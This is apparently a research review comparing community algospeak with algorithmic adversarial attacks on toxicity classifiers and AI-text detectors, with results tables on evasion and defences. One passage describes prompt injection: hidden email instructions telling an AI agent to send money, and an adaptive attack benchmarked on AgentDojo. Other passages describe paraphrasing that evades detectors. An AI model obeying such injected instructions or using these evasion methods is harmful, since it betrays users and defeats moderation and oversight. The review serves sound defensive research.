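Engineered disguises closely resemble human ones only when the algorithm starts from material that people have written. Algorithms that alter letters by fixed rules produce many spellings that hardly anyone uses, and algorithms that replace words tend to pick much rarer words than people do. The resemblance is weakest when a human code depends on shared knowledge, such as a joke or a news event.

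### Machine-made spellings in real comments

Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, tested three algorithms that alter the letters of a word. TextBugger imitates typing errors, for example by swapping neighbouring letters. VIPER adds accents, and DeepWordBug, as they describe it, replaces characters with ones that look similar. They took a set of offensive words, generated every variant each algorithm could make, and searched for those variants in real comments.

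The first test covered five words on Reddit, and a variant counted as real if at least 50 people had used it. Of TextBugger's 244 variants, 126 (51.6%) were real, compared with one of VIPER's 31 and none of DeepWordBug's 31. A second test used more than 3,000 offensive words and 34 million comments on online news. TextBugger's share fell to 7.1%, and VIPER's and DeepWordBug's were both below 0.3%.

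A match shows only that someone typed the same string of letters. TextBugger can turn "dumb" into "dub" and "garbage" into "garage", so some of its matches are probably ordinary words rather than disguises.

People alter words in ways that these algorithms don't. They capitalise part of a word to highlight another word inside it, as in "democRATs", or split a word with hyphens, as in "de-pres-sion". They also repeat letters ("diiirty"), insert emoticons and add letters that don't change the sound. Le and colleagues found no fixed rules behind these spellings, and some make sense only in context.

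Many of these changes do more than hide a word. The capitals in "democRATs" add an insult, and the extra letters in "diiirty" add emphasis. Someone designing an attack that must preserve the exact meaning has no reason to add either.

### How ANTHRO collects human spellings

Le and colleagues built ANTHRO to use such spellings instead of inventing rules for them. It extracted more than 600,000 human-written perturbations, meaning altered spellings that people wrote themselves, from 18 million texts. The texts came from nine collections, which included Reddit comments, news comments and search queries. ANTHRO works as follows:

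1. Give every word in the collection a code for its sound. The code extends Soundex, an old system for indexing surnames, which keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. ANTHRO's version also treats lookalike characters as letters, so "0" counts as "o", and it can keep more than one letter at the start.
2. File words with the same code together. "Dirty" and "dirrrty" both have the code DI630.
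3. To find alternative spellings of a word, look up its code and keep the entries within a set edit distance.

The sound code and the edit distance together serve as a proxy for whether two words mean the same thing. Neither is enough alone, since "garbage" and "gabrage" look alike but sound different, and words with quite different spellings can share a sound code.

For the attacks, Le and colleagues kept the first two letters and allowed only one edit. This setting excludes "seggs" and even "dirrrty", which is two edits from "dirty". No sensible setting would match "unalive" to "kill", because the words share neither sound nor spelling. On Instagram, the more heavily altered spellings were the ones that grew after the ban, so ANTHRO limited to one edit would miss much of the change.

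Not every unusual spelling that people write is a disguise. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) point out in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* that the people who wrote the comments in their datasets faced no toxicity filter and so had no reason to hide anything. One of those datasets consists of Wikipedia comments, and ANTHRO's texts also include about two million toxic comments from Wikipedia. ANTHRO's collection therefore mixes evasive spellings with typos and those meant as jokes or for emphasis.

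### Human spellings, chosen by an algorithm

ANTHRO attacks a classifier with much the same loop as TextFooler, but it tries the collected spellings of each word instead of synonyms. It is a hybrid, because people wrote the spellings but the algorithm chooses among them using scores that ordinary users never see.

The table compares how often the attacks' spellings appeared in news comments with how often the attacks got toxic texts past two classifiers. The success rates are averages over three datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying.

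| Attack | Spellings found in news comments | Success against BERT | Success against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 7.1% | 83% | 79% |
| VIPER | 0.1% | 7% | Over 99% |
| DeepWordBug | 0.3% | 58% | 44% |
| ANTHRO | 55.7% | 75% | 85% |

An attack can succeed without realistic spellings. VIPER fooled RoBERTa almost every time with accented letters that hardly anyone uses. It failed against BERT only because the version tested strips accents before processing the text. That version also ignores capitalization, so it treats "democRATs" and "democrats" as the same word. RoBERTa distinguishes capitals from lowercase letters, which is partly why ANTHRO did better against it than against BERT.

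Only 55.7% of ANTHRO's own spellings turned up in the 34 million comments, which appear to be separate from the texts it drew on. That figure is a more realistic benchmark than 100% for TextBugger's 7.1%, which is still far lower.

The higher success rates in the abstract, about 83% against BERT and 91% against RoBERTa, are for a combined attack that can choose from both ANTHRO's spellings and TextBugger's. These rates hold even when a program first tries to correct the spelling. Under the same conditions, ANTHRO alone averaged 63% against BERT and 84% against RoBERTa.

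Le and colleagues also asked people to compare ANTHRO with TextBugger on toxic comments where both attacks had fooled BERT. Crowd workers and professional annotators saw the original comment and the two altered versions. They judged which altered version better preserved the meaning and, in a separate task, which one a person was more likely to have written. A score of 0.5 would mean the two attacks did equally well.

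| Judges | ANTHRO's score for meaning | ANTHRO's score for seeming human |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Professional annotators | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Each score is based on only about 50 comparisons, but all four are significantly above 0.5. The judges said that ANTHRO's spellings looked like genuine typos and were easier to read. Some relied on what they had seen on Reddit and YouTube, or searched Reddit to check whether people used a spelling. TextBugger is easy to beat here because it produces forms like "ewited" for "edited". The scores show that ANTHRO did better, but they don't measure how often its texts kept their meaning.

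### What the search adds

Le and colleagues ran another test that helps separate the effect of the spellings from that of the search. They replaced random words in 200 toxic comments with human-written spellings. Perspective's score fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when they altered a quarter of each text and to 0.82 when they altered half. When the combined attack chose the words and spellings, the score fell to 0.12. Le and colleagues call this score precision, but all the comments were toxic, so it is presumably the share that Perspective still caught.

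The combined attack could also choose from TextBugger's spellings, so the search may explain only part of the difference. Still, human spellings alone did fairly little damage, and the random test is closer to what a person does when disguising words without seeing any scores.

*NoisyHate* (2023) is a dataset for testing moderation models on spellings that people have altered online. In the published version, Ye, Le and Lee (2025) report that people wrote and verified these altered spellings, and that the spellings differ in character from the algorithm-generated ones in earlier datasets. A classifier's results on one kind of dataset may therefore not carry over to the other.

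Kurita and colleagues' attack generates disguises automatically but, like an ordinary user, works without scores from the classifier it targets. It learns from public data which words are associated with toxicity, then disguises them by scrambling their inner letters, swapping in lookalike characters or substituting a similar spelling. It also copies harmless phrases from the comment and adds them to the end. On one dataset, a BERT classifier caught 91% of toxic comments before the attack and 60% after it. Ten people rated the toxicity of 200 of the comments in their original or altered form, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the two, so readers probably still understood most of the abuse.

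### People and algorithms attack the same classifier

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had 43 crowd workers do by hand what BAE and TextFooler do automatically. The workers replaced single words in film reviews, trying to make a RoBERTa classifier misjudge them while keeping the meaning and grammar. After each change they saw the classifier's new confidence, and the interface highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier. Other people then judged the sentiment and naturalness of the altered reviews.

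The table compares the workers with four algorithms on the same 170 reviews. FGA is the faster version of GeneticAttack, and SememePSO picks replacements that share basic units of meaning with the original word.

| Attacker | Attack success rate | Successful attacks that kept the sentiment | Queries per successful attack | Reviews with more grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 58% | 11 | 35% |
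| FGA | 38% | 86% | 3,558 | 37% |
| BAE | 43% | 82% | 293 | 92% |
| TextFooler | 99% | 93% | 515 | 57% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 | 22% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of reviews in which the attack fooled the classifier without changing the sentiment, which was about 28% for people, 35% for BAE and 92% for TextFooler. Among the attacks that did both, the ones people wrote were about as natural as the algorithms'.

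Mozes and colleagues emphasise how few queries people needed, but the figure of 11 leaves out the queries used for the highlighting, which takes roughly one per word. Film reviews of this kind often run to 200 words or more, so the true gap in queries between people and BAE may be small. Still, nobody could have asked the workers to make thousands of attempts per review.

People struggled mainly with keeping the meaning. In a practice task without that requirement, their word replacements fooled the classifier 86% of the time. Deceptive reviews they wrote from scratch fooled it 80% of the time. Replacing one word at a time suits an algorithm better than a person, who would normally rephrase the sentence.

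A follow-up paper, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022), compared the words that each attacker chose, using only the altered reviews that had kept their sentiment. All the attackers tended to replace common words with rarer ones, such as "annoying" with "galling". The paper's averages imply that people's replacements were typically about half as common as the original words, BAE's about a seventh as common, and TextFooler's about a twelfth.

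People's replacements were also closer in meaning to the originals than those of every algorithm except FGA. About 21% of people's new words expressed a sentiment, the same share as SememePSO's, compared with 14% of TextFooler's and 4% of BAE's. In a review that called a film one of the "dullest" ever, a worker changed "dullest" to "simplest", while BAE changed it to "liest", which isn't a word.

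This experiment shows how people search for a weakness when they can watch the classifier's confidence. It provides little evidence about community vocabulary, because each worker worked alone on a film review, without an audience that might already know a code.

### Soundalikes on Weibo

Chinese internet users try to get past censors with soundalikes such as "river crab", which in Chinese sounds almost like "harmonise", a slang term for censorship. Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015) automated the practice and tested it on Weibo in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*.

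Their algorithm replaced each character of a censored keyword with one that sounded the same, ignoring tone. It favoured common characters and picked at random from the 20 highest-scoring combinations, without checking whether the result meant anything. Because the choice was random, censors had no fixed list of substitutes to block. The researchers estimated that blocking every possible soundalike would catch about 47,000 innocent posts a day for each keyword.

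But the randomness also keeps any one substitute from becoming a convention. "River crab" spread as a meme because people kept repeating it. A reader who sees a new soundalike every time has to work out the intended word from the sound and the rest of the post.

The researchers used new accounts to repost 608 posts that Weibo had censored, each in its original form and with soundalikes. They watched the posts for 48 hours.

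| Outcome | Original posts | Posts with soundalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 552 | 576 |
| Removed while the account stayed open | 31 | 177 |
| Gone for another reason, such as a closed account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |
| Average life of the removed posts | 1.3 hours | 3.9 hours |

The tripled survival time that the abstract emphasises for altered posts applies only to the second row, which includes just 31 original posts. About the same number of posts survived in each group, so the soundalikes may have delayed censorship without preventing it. The setting was also unusually lenient, since the accounts had no followers and many of the topics were old. Weibo had previously censored all the unaltered posts, yet more than half were still visible after two days.

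In the comprehension test, three Chinese speakers read each post, knowing that some words had been replaced by soundalikes. For 605 of the 608 posts, most readers reported no difficulty with the content. Yet readers recovered all the original keywords in only 30% of the readings, and at least half in 60%, even though the researchers accepted partial matches.

A reader who says a post was easy may therefore have missed the name or event that the writer wanted to get past the censor. The readers also had a hint, which a real audience wouldn't receive, though the original writer's followers would have known more about the subject.

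### Inventing a nickname worth repeating

*Be Appropriate and Funny* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2014) compared human and machine-made nicknames for public figures on Weibo. One user-made nickname for the politician Zhou Yongkang was "Instant Noodles", because his name shares a character with a well-known noodle brand. The study first sorted 548 user-made nicknames by purpose. Only 7% served mainly to avoid censorship, while 26% were mainly humorous or vivid and 16% mainly expressed a strong feeling. Most of the others had mixed or different purposes.

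They then automated seven of the methods people used and had nine regular users of Chinese social media rate the results. Each score is out of 100, and a nickname that a rater couldn't identify scored zero for humour and aptness.

| Measure | 187 nicknames by people | 382 nicknames by algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 76 | 67 |
| Funny | 76 | 46 |
| Apt | 79 | 43 |

For nicknames based on sound, the algorithm scored about the same as people for recognition (76 to 75), but its nicknames were much less funny. It did far worse at comparing someone to a historical figure, scoring 5 for recognition where people scored 66. The researchers didn't attempt nicknames based on a person's reputation, the most common kind that people write. One nickname for Barack Obama, "Staring at the Sea", came from a piece of calligraphy he had received in China, so an algorithm would have to follow the news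 to invent it.

The algorithm's nicknames were also less memorable. They made up two-thirds of all the nicknames but only a fifth of those the raters correctly recalled afterwards. Memorability matters because a community code stays in use only if people repeat it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the more recognisable nicknames on an automatic decoder trained on human examples. It detected fewer of the machine-made nicknames, presumably because they followed unfamiliar patterns. However, it identified the people they referred to more accurately, because the human nicknames were less direct.

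### Language models as coiners

Large language models can draw on far more slang and news than those systems could, and researchers have begun to use them to simulate how codes develop. In *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* (2024), some language-model agents adapt their wording to communicate about a restricted subject while another agent enforces the rules. *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (2025) adds a genetic algorithm and gives the agents separate strategies for evading the rules and for conveying the information.

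In these simulations, a code has to make sense to a reader as well as get past a moderator. Most attacks on classifiers leave out the first requirement. Fillies and colleagues think malicious bots built on language models already have the same two aims. But the agents exchanging the codes are also language models, so they may easily understand a code that would puzzle people, or miss one that a community finds obvious.

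*How do Language Models Generate Slang* (Wu and Sun, 2025) compares 58,197 slang examples from GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B with 9,115 entries from the Online Slang Dictionary. The dictionary entries were split fairly evenly between new words and existing words with new meanings, while both models produced mostly new words. When Wu and Sun gave GPT-4o meanings from the dictionary to express, it reused existing words more often, but still less often than people did.

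GPT-4o's new words were also more elaborate, averaging 2.4 to 2.6 meaningful parts, compared with 2.0 in the dictionary. Llama's were simpler, averaging 1.7. Human slang dealt largely with sex, money and insults, while GPT-4o's dealt with topics such as energy, laughter and surprise. Wu and Sun suggest that training models to avoid offensive output may have caused this difference.

If the same tendencies carried over to algospeak, these models would seldom use an ordinary word such as "accountant" or "mascara" to hide another meaning, and would avoid many of the subjects people need codes for. However, Wu and Sun asked for slang rather than disguises, and both models are now old. A newer model given examples of a community's posts might imitate its vocabulary much better.

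## Is community evasive language a kind of adversarial example?

Some community evasive language is a kind of adversarial example. A post that uses a code word to get a forbidden message past a moderation classifier fits most definitions. The term fits badly when the post breaks no rule, or when the writer uses the word out of habit and isn't trying to fool anything.

Fillies and colleagues distinguish algospeak from adversarial attacks more sharply. They cite BAE and HMGC as research on the trade-off between evading a classifier and keeping the meaning, and write that algospeak differs because it is organic, community-driven and reliant on shared context. They make this claim in one sentence and don't test it. The differences are real, but most are matters of degree, and in their own definition and data they treat algospeak much like an engineered attack.

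### How the two compare

The table describes typical cases, and there are exceptions in nearly every row.

| Point of comparison | BAE and HMGC | Algospeak |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of change | One text | A vocabulary that many people use |
| Feedback | Scores from the classifier or a local imitation of it | Removals, falling views and rumour |
| Original text | Always exists | May never have existed |
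| Basis of the meaning | Words that already mean something similar | Resemblance to the old word, or a new convention |
| Reader | Should not notice the change | Usually recognises the disguise and accepts it |
| Lifespan | Until the classifier changes | From a short fashion to permanent slang |
| Motive | Testing a classifier, or passing machine text off as human | Avoiding removal, often mixed with humour or group identity |

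The clearest difference is that an adversarial example is a single text, while "unalive" is a word that people can use to write thousands of adversarial examples. BAE also produces many altered texts, but it picks each replacement for one sentence and one classifier. Unlike those replacements, a code word works only if people remember it and repeat it.

The simulations in *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* and *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* fall between adversarial examples and community evasive language. Their codes develop over repeated conversations rather than being computed for one text, but language models produce them instead of a human community.

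### Learning from a platform's reactions

An attack like TextFooler may use hundreds of classifier scores to alter one text. The TikTok creators interviewed in 2022 also worked by trial and error, but they saw only whether a video stayed up and how many people watched it.

This difference depends on the platform as much as on the attacker, because some platforms respond at once. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik et al., 2026) found that players who saw their messages masked often tried one variant after another, which is close to a black-box attack done by hand. Some published algorithmic attacks also need no more feedback than a creator gets, since they use only the classifier's final decision.

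A community can make up for poor feedback because many users can test a classifier and share what they learn. Each post is a query with a yes-or-no answer. On Instagram, users came up with hundreds of altered spellings of restricted hashtags, far more than one person would be likely to try. But the answers are unreliable, because a drop in views may have another cause and a rumour about a forbidden word can spread even if it is false.

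### Does there have to be an original text?

BAE starts from a finished review, and the semantics constraint that Morris and colleagues describe compares the altered text with the original. An evasive post may have no original, because someone used to writing "unalive" doesn't first write "kill" and then replace it. A researcher could reconstruct a plain version, but "unalive" can stand for "kill", "dead" or "suicide", and each gives a different original to compare with the post.

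A broader definition avoids this problem. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to cause a model to make a mistake. They classify attacks by what the attacker is allowed to submit. Only the first two rules in the table require an original input.

| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Example |
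|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can tell | No convincing real case found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that has to get past a face scanner and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that delivers the required content | Email spam |
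| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The rule for spam fits algospeak best. Just as a spammer can write a message from scratch as long as it delivers the advertisement, a creator can rephrase a sentence, drop a word or replace it with a gesture if viewers still get the point.

Fillies and colleagues nevertheless define algospeak as a content-preserving change. Their formal definition begins with an original text θ, which someone alters by an amount d to produce a new text x. The share of the audience that understands is the average, over the possible alterations, of

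S(θ, x) · P(a reader from the community infers the intended meaning from x)

S, the first factor, is 1 if x has the same meaning as θ and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers place the same kind of constraint on BAE. Only the second factor depends on the community.

### Old synonyms and new conventions

The first factor treats two texts as either having the same meaning or not, regardless of who reads them. That is reasonable for "film" and "movie", but "accountant" means "sex worker" only to people who know the code, so S has no definite value until someone specifies the readers.

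Whether a substitution preserves meaning can also change while the text and the classifier stay the same. The first person to write "accountant" for "sex worker" would have failed any test of semantic preservation, because the words were unrelated. Later users had readers who understood the two terms as synonyms. BAE can't rely on this kind of shared usage, because each of its replacements has to make sense to readers who have never seen it used that way.

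Still, ordinary synonyms are also conventions, though older and more widely shared. Many community disguises don't depend on a new convention. Readers can work out "auti$m" from its letters, just as they can work out an algorithm's misspellings. Le and colleagues found about half of one algorithm's spellings in real Reddit comments.

Writers who alter spellings don't always want to keep exactly the same meaning. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which presents a database of spellings that people have altered, gives the example "repubLIEcans". A strict semantics constraint would reject this spelling because the capitals add an accusation of lying, but that accusation may be the writer's main reason for using it.

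### Readers who go along with the disguise

Like algospeak, some attacks on classifiers have an audience that knows about the disguise. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and alters the picture to escape automatic copyright detection. The viewers are colluding with the streamer against the classifier. They can see that the picture is oddly cropped, but they put up with it because they want to watch the match.

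Morris and colleagues apply the same reasoning to text. When people knowingly download an altered, pirated document, for example, they drop the non-suspicion constraint and require only that the meaning be preserved. Their definition can therefore include algospeak written for willing readers.

Viewers can watch the cropped boxing stream without preparation, but readers of algospeak have to learn what "accountant" means before the post makes sense. Readers who then use the word help to maintain the convention, so Fillies and colleagues are right to emphasise the community in this respect.

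Some readers of a disguised message are not the writer's partners. The target of a disguised insult hasn't agreed to take part, but the insult still works if that person understands it. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar distinction for an attacker who posts a compromising image to harass the person in it. They treat the people who see the image as third parties who neither help nor oppose the attacker.

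Humanising attacks such as HMGC are often meant to deceive the reader as well as the detector. A student who disguises a machine-written essay, for example, needs the teacher to believe that a person wrote it. This makes HMGC less like algospeak than an attack on a toxicity filter is, even though Fillies and colleagues put HMGC and BAE in the same category.

### Do attackers need to hide their changes?

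Researchers disagree about whether the changes in an adversarial example must go unnoticed by readers. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) treats this as a requirement, under which an obvious respelling such as "seggs" could not be an adversarial example. The paper adds that researchers have to use automatic measures in place of human judgment because asking people is slow and expensive.

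Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that an attacker could exploit only with an indistinguishable change, and found no convincing case. A subtle change can be easier to deny and can work for longer before anyone notices, but an attacker who can't find one will usually settle for an obvious change. Researchers often justify studying subtle changes with the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wanted cars to miss the sign could knock it over.

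Most of their cases involve images, sound or software. Chen and colleagues made the argument for text and tested it. They built a simple attack called ROCKET, which misspells words and adds distracting ones, and compared it with published attacks that also used only the classifier's decisions.

The table shows the success rates of attacks on a BERT classifier and the average number of queries they used, on a set of hateful and offensive tweets. Human annotators scored how well altered toxic posts kept their meaning, up to a maximum of 2. DeepWordBug alters letters, and its row shows results for the stronger of its two settings.

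| Attack | Attack success rate | Queries | Meaning kept (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 |
| DeepWordBug | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 |

ROCKET kept the abuse almost intact, while BERT-Attack, which takes its replacements from a masked language model, mostly destroyed it. ROCKET's crude spellings would therefore work better for someone who wanted to insult people. The evidence about what real attackers do is less direct, because Chen and colleagues based ROCKET's rules only partly on real users' posts. They also drew on research papers, practitioners' experience and their own intuition.

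The results also provide little evidence about messages that readers have to trust. On two sets of spam emails, none of the attacks succeeded more than 6.5% of the time. ROCKET fooled a detector of computer-generated product reviews 97% of the time, but the annotators judged whether the altered texts kept their meaning, not whether a shopper would believe the reviews.

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that an altered text is no real threat if people can't understand it or if they suspect that a computer has changed it. In their example, an attack gets a fake news story past a detector but fills it with absurd names, so readers have little reason to believe it. In their survey, participants picked out 52% of the words that attacks had altered.

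The two sides disagree less than their wording suggests. Gilmer and colleagues reject the requirement that an altered input be indistinguishable from its original, but they keep a separate rule for inputs that must look genuine. Dyrmishi and colleagues require text that looks as if a person wrote it, which readers can judge without seeing an original. Dyrmishi and colleagues have the better argument for phishing and fake reviews, but they go too far when they extend it to hate speech, because a respelled insult can still insult people who notice the respelling.

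Algospeak also exposes a gap in their questionnaire, which asked whether a text was "written by a human" or "computer-altered". A reader who sees "seggs" knows that the word has been altered, probably by a person, and so can notice the change without suspecting a machine.

Suspicion is an imperfect test even for ordinary text. Tonni and colleagues describe a film-review sentence from an earlier experiment. Ten judges split evenly over whether a person had written the original, and they did so again for the version TextFooler had altered.

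### When evasion corrects the classifier

The definition by Morris and colleagues starts with a text that the classifier labels correctly, but many creators say they use algospeak because the classifier mislabels their ordinary wording.

Suppose a platform's rules allow sex education, but the classifier that enforces them wrongly removes a teacher's post containing the word "sex". The teacher writes "seggs" instead, and the classifier lets the post through. The change turned a wrong decision into a correct one, so the altered post isn't an adversarial example under the definition by Morris and colleagues. It doesn't meet the broader definition either, because the teacher designed it to prevent an error.

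If someone uses the same spelling to advertise something the rules forbid, the classifier's second decision is wrong and the post is an adversarial example. Whether a post counts as one therefore depends on the platform's rules and on what the classifier is supposed to detect, not just on the wording. A classifier meant to find every post about sex, whether or not the rules allow it, would be wrong to miss the teacher's post too.

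Nobody outside the platforms knows how often each case occurs, because the interviews and surveys record only what users believe. But any study that counts every successful use of algospeak as a classifier failure will count some posts that should have stayed up anyway.

### What the 2026 dataset can test

Fillies and colleagues estimated the MUM point from 700 artificially disguised sentences. For each one, GPT-4o picked the words that had most influenced its verdict, and one researcher disguised them in order of influence.

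BAE also ranks words by their influence on a model before it changes them. It measures that influence by deleting words, whereas GPT-4o named the words directly. BAE stops once the classifier's label changes, while the researcher disguised more and more words to reach five fixed levels. Still, a model's output determined which words the researcher disguised, and every disguised sentence was made from an original.

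This affects which words the study disguised. The paper's example is the false claim that wearing a mask starves the brain of oxygen and kills the wearer. The first altered version replaces "brain" and "die" with emoji, the next also replaces "oxygen", and a later one replaces "mask". Creators do disguise words about death, but someone going by rumours of forbidden words would have little reason to hide "brain" or "oxygen" and would probably start with "mask".

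The dataset also leaves out the process that is supposed to make algospeak organic. No other users adopted, changed or abandoned the researcher's substitutes, so none could become a convention.

Fillies and colleagues acknowledge that disguises written for a study may not capture organic algospeak. Their data can still show whether heavier disguise lowers both detection and understanding, but not whether community language behaves differently from engineered text, because all the text in the data was engineered.

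A fairer test would use real posts, preferably from before and after a word became common. It would need readers from inside and outside the community, and classifiers trained at known dates. Researchers could then disguise the same messages with BAE and see whether familiarity helps readers more with the community's words than with BAE's, as the claim by Fillies and colleagues implies it should.

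Their own account also extends algospeak beyond communities to malicious bots built on language models. A bot could copy a community's words or invent new ones. If the new words count as algospeak, the definition can't require algospeak to be organic.

### When a code becomes an ordinary word

When enough people adopt a code word, it becomes an ordinary word with its own meaning and tone, as "unalive" has begun to do. Someone who picks it up from friends may not know that it began as a way to avoid moderation.

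A classifier may miss a threat that contains "unalive" simply because its training data are older than the word. Classifiers miss new slang for the same reason, even when nobody coined it to evade anything. A miss therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the writer attacked the classifier.

The definition that Gilmer and colleagues use separates these cases by intention. Two people can post the same sentence to the same effect, one to get past the filter and the other out of habit, and only the first has produced an adversarial example. Because the text is identical, neither the classifier nor researchers who collect such posts can reliably tell the two apart. The researchers therefore can't say how many of the errors come from deliberate evasion and how many from ordinary changes in the language.

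Gilmer and colleagues also consider what happens when attacker and defender keep responding to each other. If an attacker's method doesn't depend on the current classifier, the defender can collect examples of it and train on them, but if the method changes with every new classifier, past examples are a poor guide to later attacks. An established evasive word doesn't depend on the classifier, because people go on using it whatever the platform does. Coining a new word after each ban is a method that changes in response, and it can continue long after any particular word has stopped evading detection.

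New training data also help less with some words than with others. "Unalive" has no older everyday meaning, so a classifier can learn it much like any new word. "Accountant" and "mascara" are harder to learn as codes because they keep their ordinary meanings however popular the codes become, and most people who write them mean them literally.

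## What defends a classifier against each?

Retraining and automatic clean-up can work well against an engineered attack that the defender has already seen, but a new attack may get through. Community vocabulary is harder to defend against because the defender has to learn what each new word means, and many codes are ordinary words that most people use innocently. Any of these defences can make a classifier flag more harmless text.

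### Ten rounds of retraining

Adversarial training adds altered texts, with their correct labels, to a classifier's training data. Let L(x) be the classifier's error on an original text and L(x′) its error on the altered version. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, in effect minimise the sum, over all training texts, of

(1 − α) · L(x) + α · L(x′)

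The number α sets how much the altered texts count. With α = 0 this is ordinary training.

Zhou and colleagues tried adversarial training against their own attack, HMGC, which swaps words until an AI-text detector classifies machine-written text as human. They split 90,000 texts into ten batches. In each round, they attacked one batch, added 80% of the results to the detector's training data, and tested on the remaining 1,800 texts. The next round's attack targeted the retrained detector.

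| Round | Attack success rate | Seconds per attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 9 |
| 2 | 98.3% | 15 |
| 3 | 95.2% | 21 |
| 4 | 67.4% | 26 |
| 5 | 40.8% | 30 |
| 6 | 21.3% | 32 |
| 7 | 12.5% | 33 |
| 8 | 9.5% | 33 |
| 9 | 12.2% | 33 |
| 10 | 14.9% | 32 |

The first two retrainings barely helped. Progress stopped after about seven rounds, when the detector had been trained on some 50,000 altered texts. The paper doesn't explain why the attack became slightly more effective again in the last two rounds.

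This test was demanding in one respect, because HMGC could use the gradients of each new version of the detector. But every round used the same attack, and Zhou and colleagues describe the training as a defence against "one specific form of attack". They didn't test whether the hardened detector also resisted paraphrasing or a different word-swapping attack. The extra time is also a weak deterrent, since half a minute would hardly matter to a student with one essay, though it would slow down someone posting thousands of texts.

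Retraining also seems to have made the detector mislabel more human texts as machine-written. Zhou and colleagues don't report this error rate directly, but their other figures imply that it was about 10% in round eight, compared with 2–4% in round one. They conclude that the detector is still impractical because it labels more than 10% of the disguised texts as human.

### Training on paraphrases

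In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detector that has learned from one paraphraser can cope with another. They trained a detector to sort news articles into four classes: human, lightly edited by AI, heavily rewritten by AI and fully AI-generated. They then added versions of the AI texts rewritten by the paraphraser DIPPER. The table shows the detector's accuracy when GPT-4o produced the AI texts. The training data never included GPT-5.1's paraphrases.

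| Training data | Unaltered texts | With DIPPER paraphrases | GPT-5.1 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paraphrases | 98.1% | 77.0% | 62.1% |
| Texts paraphrased once | 98.6% | 94.8% | 86.9% |
| Texts paraphrased once and twice | 96.4% | 94.0% | 87.2% |

Most of the benefit remained on the unseen paraphraser, and performance on unaltered texts did not drop. A quarter of the single paraphrases was enough to reach 90.8% on the DIPPER test. A second round of paraphrasing added almost no further benefit.

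Zhao and colleagues paraphrased only texts that AI had helped to write, so the detector could have learned to label any text with traces of a paraphraser "not human". It might therefore mislabel an article that a person wrote alone and then ran through a paraphraser.

Neither paraphraser was trying to beat the detector. Attacks that use a detector's scores to choose their wording are much stronger, and Wang, Zhu and Chen note that these attacks get past even detectors built to be robust.

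Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik tested a defence against an attack that adapts. Their classifier looks for malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads, such as a line in an email telling the agent to send someone money. They trained it on a language model's paraphrases of such instructions, without checking whether the paraphrases fooled the classifier. They then ran AutoDojo, which keeps rewriting an instruction according to how the defended agent responds.

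On the AgentDojo benchmark, this attack succeeded 52.5% of the time against an undefended agent and 8.0% of the time against one defended by a classifier without adversarial training. Adversarial training could bring that down to zero, though the agent then completed modestly fewer legitimate tasks. The tradeoff depended heavily on the kind of work. In banking tasks, the attack became much less successful with almost no loss of usefulness, whereas in GitHub tasks the agent lost a lot of usefulness for a small gain in security. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik therefore recommend choosing α separately for each use.

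This result may not extend to AI-text detection. However an attacker words a hidden instruction, it has to tell the agent to do something the user didn't ask for, and the classifier can look for that meaning. A machine-written essay needn't say anything a human essay wouldn't, so the detector can rely only on style.

Detectors may recognize only some kinds of machine writing. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram on text from base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The detectors often judged this text overwhelmingly human. With little extra training, the researchers then turned base models into paraphrasers, which balanced evading detection and preserving meaning better than the other methods they tested. They think current detectors largely pick up traces of instruction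 training. If so, adding more chatbot paraphrases to the detectors' training data would not fix this weakness. Detectors that compare writing styles can catch many disguised texts by the stylistic traces that remain, but they also fail against a paraphraser that imitates a particular person.

### Undoing the disguise

Normalisation converts a text back to a standard form before the classifier reads it. Le and colleagues added three kinds one after another and measured the success rate of attacks against RoBERTa on toxic comments. The first removes accents, the second turns lookalike characters into ordinary letters, and the third corrects spelling with a neural model called NeuSpell.

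| Attack | No clean-up | Accents removed | Lookalikes converted too | Spelling corrected too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER (accents) | 100% | 9% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug (lookalikes) | 52% | 43% | 3% | 2% |
| TextBugger (artificial typos) | 77% | 72% | 74% | 68% |
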